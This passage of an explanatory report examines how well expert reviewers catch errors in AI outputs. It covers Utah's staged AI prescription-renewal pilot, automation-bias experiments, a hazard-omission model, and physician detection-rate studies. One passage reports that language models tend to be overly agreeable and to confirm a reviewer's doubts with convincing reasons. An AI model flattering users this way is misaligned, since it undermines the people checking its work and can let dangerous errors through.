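With sampling, users get every answer immediately and experts later check some of them. Like any retrospective review, this may come too late for the first user who gets a wrong answer, so it mainly prevents repeats of the same error.

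Checking a random sample of answers works much better for common mistakes than for rare ones. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day and experts check a random 5% of them. A mistake in one answer in 100 affects 100 users a day, and about five of those answers land in the sample, so the experts will probably notice it quickly. A mistake in one answer in 10,000 affects one user a day. On average, 20 users will receive it before it appears in the sample, or 40 if the experts notice it only half the time. That may be acceptable for a badly worded cleaning procedure, but not for canning instructions that could cause botulism.

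A company can also review a larger sample of answers on dangerous topics to find mistakes there sooner. It should report those results separately, because only a random sample of all answers gives a fair estimate of how often the service is wrong.

### Staged release

Staged release combines these methods over time. Experts first review every answer before release. If the system meets agreed benchmarks, it starts releasing answers directly and experts review all of them afterwards. Later they review only a sample. A sensible plan also lists the events that return the service to full review, such as a serious injury or a change of model.

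In the early stages, experts can therefore stop an unflagged error before it reaches anyone, but by the last stage most such errors will reach users without an expert seeing them. Even if 250 early cases contained no serious error, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 12 in every 1,000 later cases.

Reviewers' mistakes in the first stage do extra damage. If a physician approves a wrong prescription, the patient receives it, and the case also counts as evidence that the system needs less review.

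### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah and Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions, are testing staged release on real patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic as long as the company follows the agreement.

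A patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts or the case looks too complex, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for one.

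The agreement sets three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Accounts of the first threshold differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported in January 2026 that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, but the signed agreement sets the threshold at 250 patients across all classes. The state later changed the threshold. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval.

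The new rule is safer because, under the old one, Doctronic could have met the threshold mostly with blood pressure tablets and then started renewing antidepressants without prior review.

In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the rest overly cautious.

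Based on these figures, the system correctly escalated about 19 out of 100 requests, in the physicians' opinion, and recommended renewal for another six or seven where the physician wanted more information. By this rough measure, it flagged about three-quarters of the requests that needed a closer look. If Utah had reviewed only flagged cases, the other quarter would have gone straight to the pharmacy.

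A second physician reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually approved the renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians approved 97% of the recommended renewals. If only the remaining 3% needed a closer look, the flags caught about nine in ten of them. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

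The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. Doctronic's analysis rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible vulnerabilities, although the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

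### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) did not think this was enough. In a letter of 20 April, it called for the immediate suspension of the programme, which it had learned about only after the launch. The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed a side effect. The board's chair, Alan Smith, feared that nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026).

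The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every renewal and that the system would have to show consistent safety before this changed. The letter also said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan but, as KUER notes, did not give their overall conclusions.

This addressed the worry about current patients well, but was less convincing about later ones, because the pilot is meant to lead to renewals that no physician has approved in advance.

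The state did tighten some terms. It removed flecainide and butalbital from the drug list and set up a working group with the board. It also proposed deleting Doctronic's disclaimer of malpractice liability, and it now says on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

Doctronic was still in the first phase in August, but Utah had approved four more pilots by October. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric medicines, such as antidepressants, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. August AI will renew other prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will plan exercises for pelvic floor problems. Neither had begun as of 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also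 signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its system can issue a first prescription, although only for topical acne treatments. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that two physicians must review every prescription in the first phase. To advance, the system must agree with the reviewers at least 95% of the time and never miss a "hard stop", a case that it must pass to a physician. The first phase covers only 100 patients, so a rare hard stop might not come up until later.

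### Why agreement does not measure accuracy

Utah decides when to reduce review based partly on how often physicians agree with the AI system. But a physician who approves everything without reading it will always agree with the system, even when it is wrong.

An agreement rate, like the override rates that the Science Council wants to monitor, means little unless someone knows how many outputs were wrong. If physicians question nine recommendations in 100, they may have caught every mistake, missed as many as they caught, or objected to nine good recommendations.

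The problem is worse when physicians see the AI system's answer first, as reviewers do in the first phase of the Utah pilot, because this makes complacency and automation bias more likely. The American College of Physicians (2026) warned the medical board about automation bias in a letter and argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to use independently.

The 97% figure adds the second physician's approvals to the first physician's, so it could not be lower than 91%. A second opinion helps only if it can also count against the system. To look for missed errors, someone would also have to recheck renewals that the first physician had approved. The choice of figure could matter, because 91% would fail Nolla's 95% benchmark and 97% would pass it.

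According to its *Healthcare AI* slides, the State of Utah has told the board that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but two physicians who see the same recommendation can make the same mistake.

The reviewer and the AI system can also lack the same facts. The physicians used the information the AI system had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges that a full medical record might contain kidney tests or a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder that the patient did not mention. According to its memorandum, the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet kidney tests are relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.

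The office recommended encouraging patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, rather than requiring it. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict requirement could exclude the people the service might help most. Pharmacists and telehealth companies also renew some prescriptions without full records. The argument about access is reasonable, but without full records, physicians and the AI system can both approve a renewal that either would have rejected if a missing test result had been available.

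A better test would have physicians decide each case before they see the AI system's answer. Other experts with the full medical records could then judge both decisions. This would cost more per case, but a company could do it for a random sample. It would also remove the incentive for lax review. When high agreement leads to less review, a company benefits if its own physicians approve the AI system's answers too readily.

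### How many reviewers a service needs

Reviewer-hours equal the number of answers reviewed multiplied by the minutes spent on each, divided by 60. A service that gives 10,000 answers a day and spends three minutes reviewing each one needs 500 reviewer-hours a day. If each person reviews for six hours a day, that takes about 83 people. If the service runs seven days a week and each reviewer works five, it needs about 117.

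Martin also spends three minutes on each procedure, so even this large team might not review well. The table shows what happens when the company changes the review time or the share of answers reviewed.

| Review arrangement | Answers reviewed per day | Minutes each | Reviewer-hours per day | People at six hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 10,000 | 3 | 500 | 83 |
| Every answer, faster | 10,000 | 1 | 167 | 28 |
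| Every answer, two reviewers | 10,000 | 6 (3 per reviewer) | 1,000 | 167 |
| Flagged answers (28%) | 2,800 | 3 | 140 | 23 |
| Flagged answers (28%), slower | 2,800 | 10 | 467 | 78 |
| 10% sample | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | 8 |
| 10% sample, slower | 1,000 | 15 | 250 | 42 |

Cutting the review time from three minutes to one reduces the number of reviewers needed by 55, but a reviewer can hardly compare a cooling procedure with a recipe in a minute. Reviewing only flagged answers may save less time than expected because these are often the hardest cases. If the software flags 28% of answers, as Doctronic's did, and each takes ten minutes to review, the company still needs 78 reviewers. Checking a 10% sample for 15 minutes per answer is much more thorough and takes half as many reviewers as checking every answer for three minutes, but it cannot protect the first user who receives a wrong answer.

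The price of the service limits how much review a company can afford. Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal in January 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review. A physician who spent three minutes on each renewal would review 20 an hour, bringing in $80 before costs. At that price, moving from full review to sampling may determine whether the service makes money, which is a good reason for someone other than the company to decide when it can make that change.

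### What an audit record should contain

Whichever design a company uses, it needs records that show what reviewers did. Doctronic must log every decision point in its system and send the state monthly figures on renewals, refusals and agreement with physicians. Such totals can reveal a sudden change, but not whether a physician opened the patient's answers before clicking "approve". To investigate an individual case, an auditor would need a record of:

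- the user's request, the questions the AI system asked, the answers, and any relevant records it could not obtain
- the system's original draft, the model version, its instructions and the sources it used
- every flag the software raised and the rules it applied, including for answers that it released without review
- who reviewed the draft, their qualifications, which documents they opened, and when they started and finished
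- whether the reviewer recorded their own judgment before seeing the draft
- the reviewer's decision, every edit and the reason for it
- the final answer and when the user received it
- any later complaint, injury, correction or second review.

Keeping the original draft is particularly important. Vedadi and colleagues found that some edits made diagnoses worse, which they could not have discovered without the notes from both before and after review.

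A reviewer may take only 20 seconds to approve a simple renewal that is obviously fine, so a pattern across many reviews is more informative than a single review time. Martin's record would show sixty approvals in three hours, with no edits and no recipes opened.

People outside the company should also read these records. Utah's policy office says that outside auditors and academic organisations will examine decision logs from its newer pilots, with patients' identities removed. Companies must also report any severe injury within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume reviewing every case before release.

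## Why do expert reviewers miss errors?

An auditor with good records can see that a reviewer approved a faulty draft, but usually not why. Martin misses errors because he lacks the training, the recipes and the time. A food microbiologist with all three will still miss some, because her attention drifts to other work once the AI system seems reliable, a thorough check can take as long as writing the document, and a polished draft leads her to think about what it contains rather than what it omits.

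The evidence for these causes is uneven. Psychologists showed the effect on attention in controlled experiments in the early 1990s. The claim that experts lose skill by working with AI rests mainly on one observational study, and a later trial found no lasting loss.

### Attention moves to other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. In its two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the first experiment in detail.

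Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four gauges. The computer normally detected and corrected gauge faults. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The experimenters told the participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

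Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. In the constant-reliability group, the computer detected 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others. In the variable-reliability group, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

The variable group soon became good at catching the computer's misses, with a detection rate above 80% after the fourth block. The constant group's rate stayed low. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. In the last 20 minutes, the computer detected no faults. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group.

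Within the constant group, the level of reliability made no significant difference to complacency. People whose computer missed seven faults in every block were about as complacent as those whose computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that consistency would matter, because people form an early opinion of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop revising it, while changes in its behavior give them a reason to keep checking.

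In the other experimental condition, where monitoring the gauges was the only task, people caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. Competing work therefore seems necessary for this kind of complacency. However, when people had several tasks, the constant group did no better than the variable group with the joystick or the fuel, so any attention its members withdrew from the gauges did not measurably improve their other work.

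Watching a pointer is much simpler than reviewing a food safety plan, and these participants were not experts. But Parasuraman and Manzey found in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither expertise nor simple practice removes complacency. This makes sense if the problem is where people look. A microbiologist knows that soup cools slowly in deep pots, but that won't help if she skips the line about pots because the last 200 drafts were fine. Practice may make this worse, since most drafts she approves without checking turn out to be correct.

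### Rare errors are harder to spot

A reviewer who checks 20 drafts a day will see a faulty one every two and a half working days on average if 2% are wrong, but only every ten weeks if 0.1% are wrong. At the lower rate, she gets little practice at recognising errors and may read carefully for weeks without finding one.

A reviewer may also never learn what she missed, because few illnesses are traced back to a draft. A long run of correct drafts looks the same to her as one with a few errors she overlooked.

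The 1993 experiment doesn't show how much the rarity of failures matters, because its most reliable computer still failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than a good AI system would. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this. According to slides hosted by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails.

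There is better evidence that experts miss things they do not expect. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. Researchers had inserted a matchbox-sized picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists failed to report it, although many had looked straight at it.

Missing the gorilla did no harm because it had no medical significance, but in another study that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma. A food safety reviewer who expects awkward wording and outdated references may likewise overlook an indoor bait station in the draft.

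### Checking can cost as much as doing the work

Some errors are quick to check for. For example, comparing two cooling times with the Food Code takes a minute. But verifying that an allergen statement is complete takes most of the work of writing it, so the AI draft saves the reviewer little more than typing.

Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to check a food safety procedure thoroughly and three minutes to read it quickly. If one procedure in 50 is wrong and a quick read finds none of the errors, thorough checks take her an extra 22.5 hours, on average, for each faulty procedure she reaches. That time is well spent if the fault could cause an outbreak but not if it is a misnumbered heading, and she can't tell in advance which it will be. Her manager can easily count the procedures she clears but would struggle to count the errors she catches.

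Ibrahim and colleagues attribute overreliance on language models partly to people's limited time and mental capacity. When a task demands more than people can process, they may accept the output without properly verifying it. A reviewer who skims a low-risk document from a well-tested system may be using her time sensibly rather than being complacent, although she often has no reliable figure for the system's error rate.

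Organisations can discourage thorough checking without meaning to. If a company introduces AI to halve the time its staff spend on food safety plans, a reviewer who takes as long as before appears to be wasting the investment.

### Fluent text looks competent

People who write about something they don't know well often show it in the text. A consultant who isn't sure of a cooling limit may leave a gap, state the limit vaguely or contradict himself two pages later. Reviewers learn to slow down when they see these signs.

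AI-written text offers fewer of these clues. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models imitate experts through citations, orderly structure and a confident tone. The models also present invented facts as fluently as true ones, so readers may mistake polish for reliability. In the pest control programme that Verburg-Hamlett tested, the dangerous section was written in the same style as the sound ones.

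A reviewer who asks the AI system about her doubts can make matters worse. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that language models tend to be overly agreeable and to reinforce what users already believe. If she asks, "These pots are fine for this recipe, aren't they?", the system may agree and supply a convincing reason. She then feels she has checked the point twice, although she has consulted only the system she was supposed to check.

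This explanation is plausible, but how much style affects error detection is uncertain. To isolate its effect, an experimenter would have to put the same errors in polished and clumsy drafts and compare how often reviewers catch them.

### A draft narrows what the expert considers

A microbiologist listing a kitchen's hazards from scratch would ask what could go wrong there. When she reviews an AI draft of the list, she is more likely to ask whether each listed hazard is correct, and she may never think about a hazard the draft left out.

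The AI system may have narrowed the subject before the reviewer sees its answer. Shin wrote 64 radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and a separate, potentially life-threatening problem, such as air trapped under pressure in the chest. When asked for all significant findings, four language models mentioned the dangerous problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they mentioned it in only 8% to 53% of scenarios, depending on the model. The models could report the problem but often omitted it because the request was about something else. One flagship model in Shin's wider set of seven showed little of this effect, so it is not inevitable.

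Shin argues that such omissions and human complacency can make each other worse. A caterer who asks a chatbot for a soup cooling procedure may get a good one that doesn't mention that the barley in the recipe contains gluten. A reviewer who then checks only the cooling procedure may miss the gluten too.

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models this problem mathematically in safety engineering. The "shadow" is the set of hazards that a reviewer fails to consider because an AI system has already written the analysis. In Siddique's running example, a company is developing a robot to care for elderly people at home. An AI system trained on general robotics lists mechanical failures and collisions but misses how someone with dementia might respond to the robot. Engineers who start from that list may miss this too.

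Siddique describes four mechanisms that reduce a reviewer's ability to find new hazards and gives each a number between 0 and 1, the share of that ability that remains after the mechanism takes effect.

| Mechanism | Effect on the reviewer | Assumed share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Hazards outside the draft's categories are harder to think of | 0.8 |
| Attention | Most effort goes into verifying listed hazards | 0.3 |
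| Confidence | The reviewer drops some of her own findings because the AI system did not list them | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers shorten the analysis because the AI system produced a draft in minutes | 0.6 |

The four shares multiply to about 0.10. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of the hazards and the AI system finds 65%. When she reviews its draft, her chance of finding a hazard it missed is 0.10 × 85%, or about 8.6%. Together they find 65% + (35% × 8.6%), or 68% of the hazards, compared with the 85% she would have found without the draft.

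The formula follows logically from Siddique's assumptions, but the drop from 85% to 68% is not an experimental result. Siddique chose the four shares as plausible illustrations and says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The 85% and 65% figures are also assumed.

The attention figure lowers the joint result the most, and it is questionable. It implies that a reviewer who spends 30% of her effort looking for new hazards finds 30% as many as she would with her full effort, but she probably finds the most obvious ones quickly. Even raising the figure to 0.7 brings the joint result up to only 72%, so the conclusion does not depend on this number alone.

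The joint result depends more on how good the AI system is. A system that found 90% of hazards would bring the joint result to 91% even with the full shadow, which is better than the engineer alone. Siddique puts the break-even point at 74%, but the paper's formula gives about 84%. Siddique doubts that current language models reach the required level for most safety analysis, though the studies cited for this mostly tested models that newer ones now outperform.

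Siddique also calculates that experts and an AI system would find 88% of hazards if they worked separately and then combined their results. That figure assumes three experts, whereas the figure for reviewing a draft assumes one. With one expert in each arrangement, the formulas give 84% for working separately and 68% for reviewing a draft. Working separately would still find many more hazards than reviewing a draft, but no longer more than the unaided engineer.

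The model also covers only omissions, not false statements such as the swapped cooling times, and it assumes that the reviewer keeps every hazard the AI system correctly identified. Even so, it makes a useful, testable prediction that a reviewer who reads an incomplete draft should find fewer of the hazards missing from it than she would have found with no draft.

### Responsibility is shared

When several people handle an AI-written food safety plan, each can reasonably believe that someone else has checked the cooling times. The developer has tested the system, a qualified individual oversees the plan, the owner signs it and an inspector may read it later. A reviewer may also assume that an automatic checker would have flagged a wrong number.

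Adding reviewers therefore helps less than one might expect. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 80% of errors. The company adds a second reviewer, and each checks less carefully because the other is there, so each now catches only 50%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 75% of errors, which is less than the first reviewer caught alone. If they tend to miss the same errors, they catch even less.

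These figures are invented, and two reviewers who each still caught 80% of errors would together catch 96%. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals, so a company can't assume that adding a second reviewer removes it.

### Skill fades with disuse

Reviewers need the skill to notice what a draft has got wrong or left out, and many of them learned it by doing the work themselves. If AI systems do most of the drafting, that skill may fade. This would matter because AI systems are sometimes wrong. By contrast, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, people who use calculators get slower at mental arithmetic, but calculators are highly reliable, so that loss is harmless.

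The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced and the three months after.

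The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies (226 of 795) before they had used AI and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and on average they had nearly 28 years of experience.

The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, because it was observational and the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. Detection remained lower after AI exposure when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find. It is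 also unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI.

The study's other results are less alarming. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and treated it as an early signal.

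A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after its removal. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. Six of the 13 doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

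The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have lost a habit of searching rather than the ability to recognise an adenoma. Another study, which both Pedersen and Zhou cite, found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps, which fits this explanation. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall of roughly five percentage points.

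The Polish pattern is more relevant to reviewers because they keep using AI every day. But neither study measured how well doctors caught the tool's mistakes, and finding a polyp on a video is not much like noticing that a hazard is missing from a plan. Nobody knows how quickly a microbiologist who has stopped writing food safety plans becomes worse at checking them.

### How many errors remain after review

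These causes lower the detection rate, so a better AI system does not necessarily mean safer advice. Let *p* be the share of AI drafts that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *h* the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. Two kinds of error reach the user. The reviewer misses a share (1 − *d*) of the wrong drafts, and introduces an error into a share *h* of the correct ones. The final error rate is therefore:

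*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

The table applies this to 1,000 drafts. All the rates are illustrative.

| AI error rate (*p*) | Detection rate (*d*) | Correct drafts spoiled (*h*) | Errors before review | Errors caught | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 0 | 20 | 16 | 0 | 4 |
| 1% | 80% | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 1% | 50% | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1% | 50% | 0.6% | 10 | 5 | 6 | 11 |

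If an AI system makes 20 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, four remain. If the company halves the system's error rate and the reviewers stay as alert as before, two remain. But if the reviewers relax and catch only half of the 10 errors, five remain, more than with the worse system. In this example, the better system leaves fewer errors only if reviewers catch more than 60% of the errors it makes.

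It is unclear whether reviewers would relax that much. In the 1993 experiment, people supervising the more reliable computer were no more complacent than those supervising the less reliable one, although both computers failed far more often than the AI systems in the table.

In the last row, review does more harm than good. As with Microsoft's diagnostic system, review helps only if the reviewer corrects more answers than she spoils, which means *pd* must be greater than (1 − *p*)*h*. Here *pd* is 0.5% and (1 − *p*)*h* is 0.594%, so for every 1,000 drafts she corrects five wrong ones and spoils about six correct ones.

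The severity of errors matters as well as their number. The review in the last row, which caught five errors and added six, was still worthwhile if the five were cooling times that could poison people and the six were wrong form numbers, but it was seriously harmful if the reverse was true. A company should therefore estimate all three rates separately for dangerous errors.

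## How often do expert reviewers catch AI errors?

Researchers have measured the detection rate in only a few settings, and the results vary widely. In the experiment most like ordinary pre-release review, doctors failed to fix about two-thirds of the faulty AI drafts they read. But typists who corrected machine-transcribed medical notes removed about nine in ten of the serious errors, so a low detection rate is not inevitable.

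### Doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages

Many US patients write to their doctors through online portals, and AI systems now draft some of the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch the mistakes in such drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, they gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

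- a typo in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Of the 20 physicians, 13 to 15 missed each error. Only five noticed the problem with the reply about the diabetic child. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected them all.

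Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without editing it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. At least four others must therefore have edited each one but left the error in. An auditor who saw those edits in a log might wrongly conclude that these physicians had checked the draft properly.

Reviewers who miss an AI system's errors have no reason to trust it less. In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

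Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, but every physician saw the same mix of good and bad drafts, so the experiment can't show whether a different mix would have changed their behaviour. Also, no one answered the messages without a draft, and some physicians might have missed the ketoacidosis even if they had written the reply themselves.

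The sample was also small. If 13 of 20 physicians miss an error, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate among similar physicians is about 41% to 85%.

### Doctors given wrong diagnoses

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in the weaknesses of AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial aimed to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias, according to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025).

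Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference sources. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

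The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians scored 84.9% on average with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

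These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was wrong. They would then have resisted bad advice more often than Biro's physicians corrected bad drafts. One likely reason is that they had to work out a diagnosis and using the AI system's opinion was optional, while Biro's physicians started from a finished reply.

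Qazi and colleagues attribute the lower scores to automation bias, but their comparison can't isolate it. The control group had good advice, not no advice. Suppose a physician would have misdiagnosed a case on her own. Good advice would have rescued her, and bad advice would have left her no worse off than before, yet her case still widens the gap between the groups. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone received it. (A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to make physicians more careful.)

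Experience gives reviewers some protection against AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories of suspicion. Before deciding on each one, they saw a category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

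| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, the most experienced radiologists resisted it more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still gave a wrong category more than half the time. Requiring a senior reviewer instead of accepting any licensed person would therefore probably catch more errors, but still far from all of them.

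Results outside medicine look similar. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Education experts who reviewed its ratings disagreed with 44% of the planted errors. They caught 51% of the false positives, where the system reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was. This fits the idea that omissions are harder to notice.

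The education experts also disagreed with 10% of the correct ratings. Overturning every rating they disagreed with would have raised accuracy only if the system was wrong more than about 19% of the time.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

Experiments with planted errors are useful despite their artificial conditions because researchers know exactly how many errors there were to find, which nobody knows in ordinary work.

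The main drawback of these experiments is that they contain far more errors than a good AI system would make. The share of wrong outputs was 22% for Biro's physicians, 30% for the later mammograms and 50% for Qazi's flawed-advice group. If reviewers check less when errors are rare, they could catch a smaller share of errors in real work than in the experiments.

Other differences could make the catch rate higher in real practice. A family doctor may remember that the child in the message has diabetes, or see it in his record, and she can phone his parents. She also knows that a real child could die, whereas in a simulation the worst outcome is a poor score. But she may be more likely to miss an error if she reaches his message at the end of a long clinic, with thirty more waiting.

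The detection rate also depends on which errors researchers choose. They can get almost any rate by making the errors obvious or obscure enough. The four errors in Biro's study ranged from a typo to a missed emergency, so their average detection rate doesn't describe AI errors in general.

Real consultations also provide some reassuring evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of PreA, a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. An algorithm did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had PreA's help from those of doctors who did not, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. The doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But a doctor can avoid copying a chatbot by ignoring it, and the trial did not measure how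 often doctors caught its mistakes.

The experiments show that qualified people often approve a wrong answer even when they have what they need to recognise the error, but they are not enough to determine how often this happens in a particular clinic, let alone in a food factory.

### Transcribed notes

The best evidence that review can work comes from speech recognition software, an older technology that can turn doctors' dictated notes into text. A professional transcriptionist edits the text, and the doctor then reviews and signs it. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes from two US health care organisations at each of these three stages. The researchers compared every version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if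 the error could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 7.4 | 468 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 14.7% |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 7.8% |

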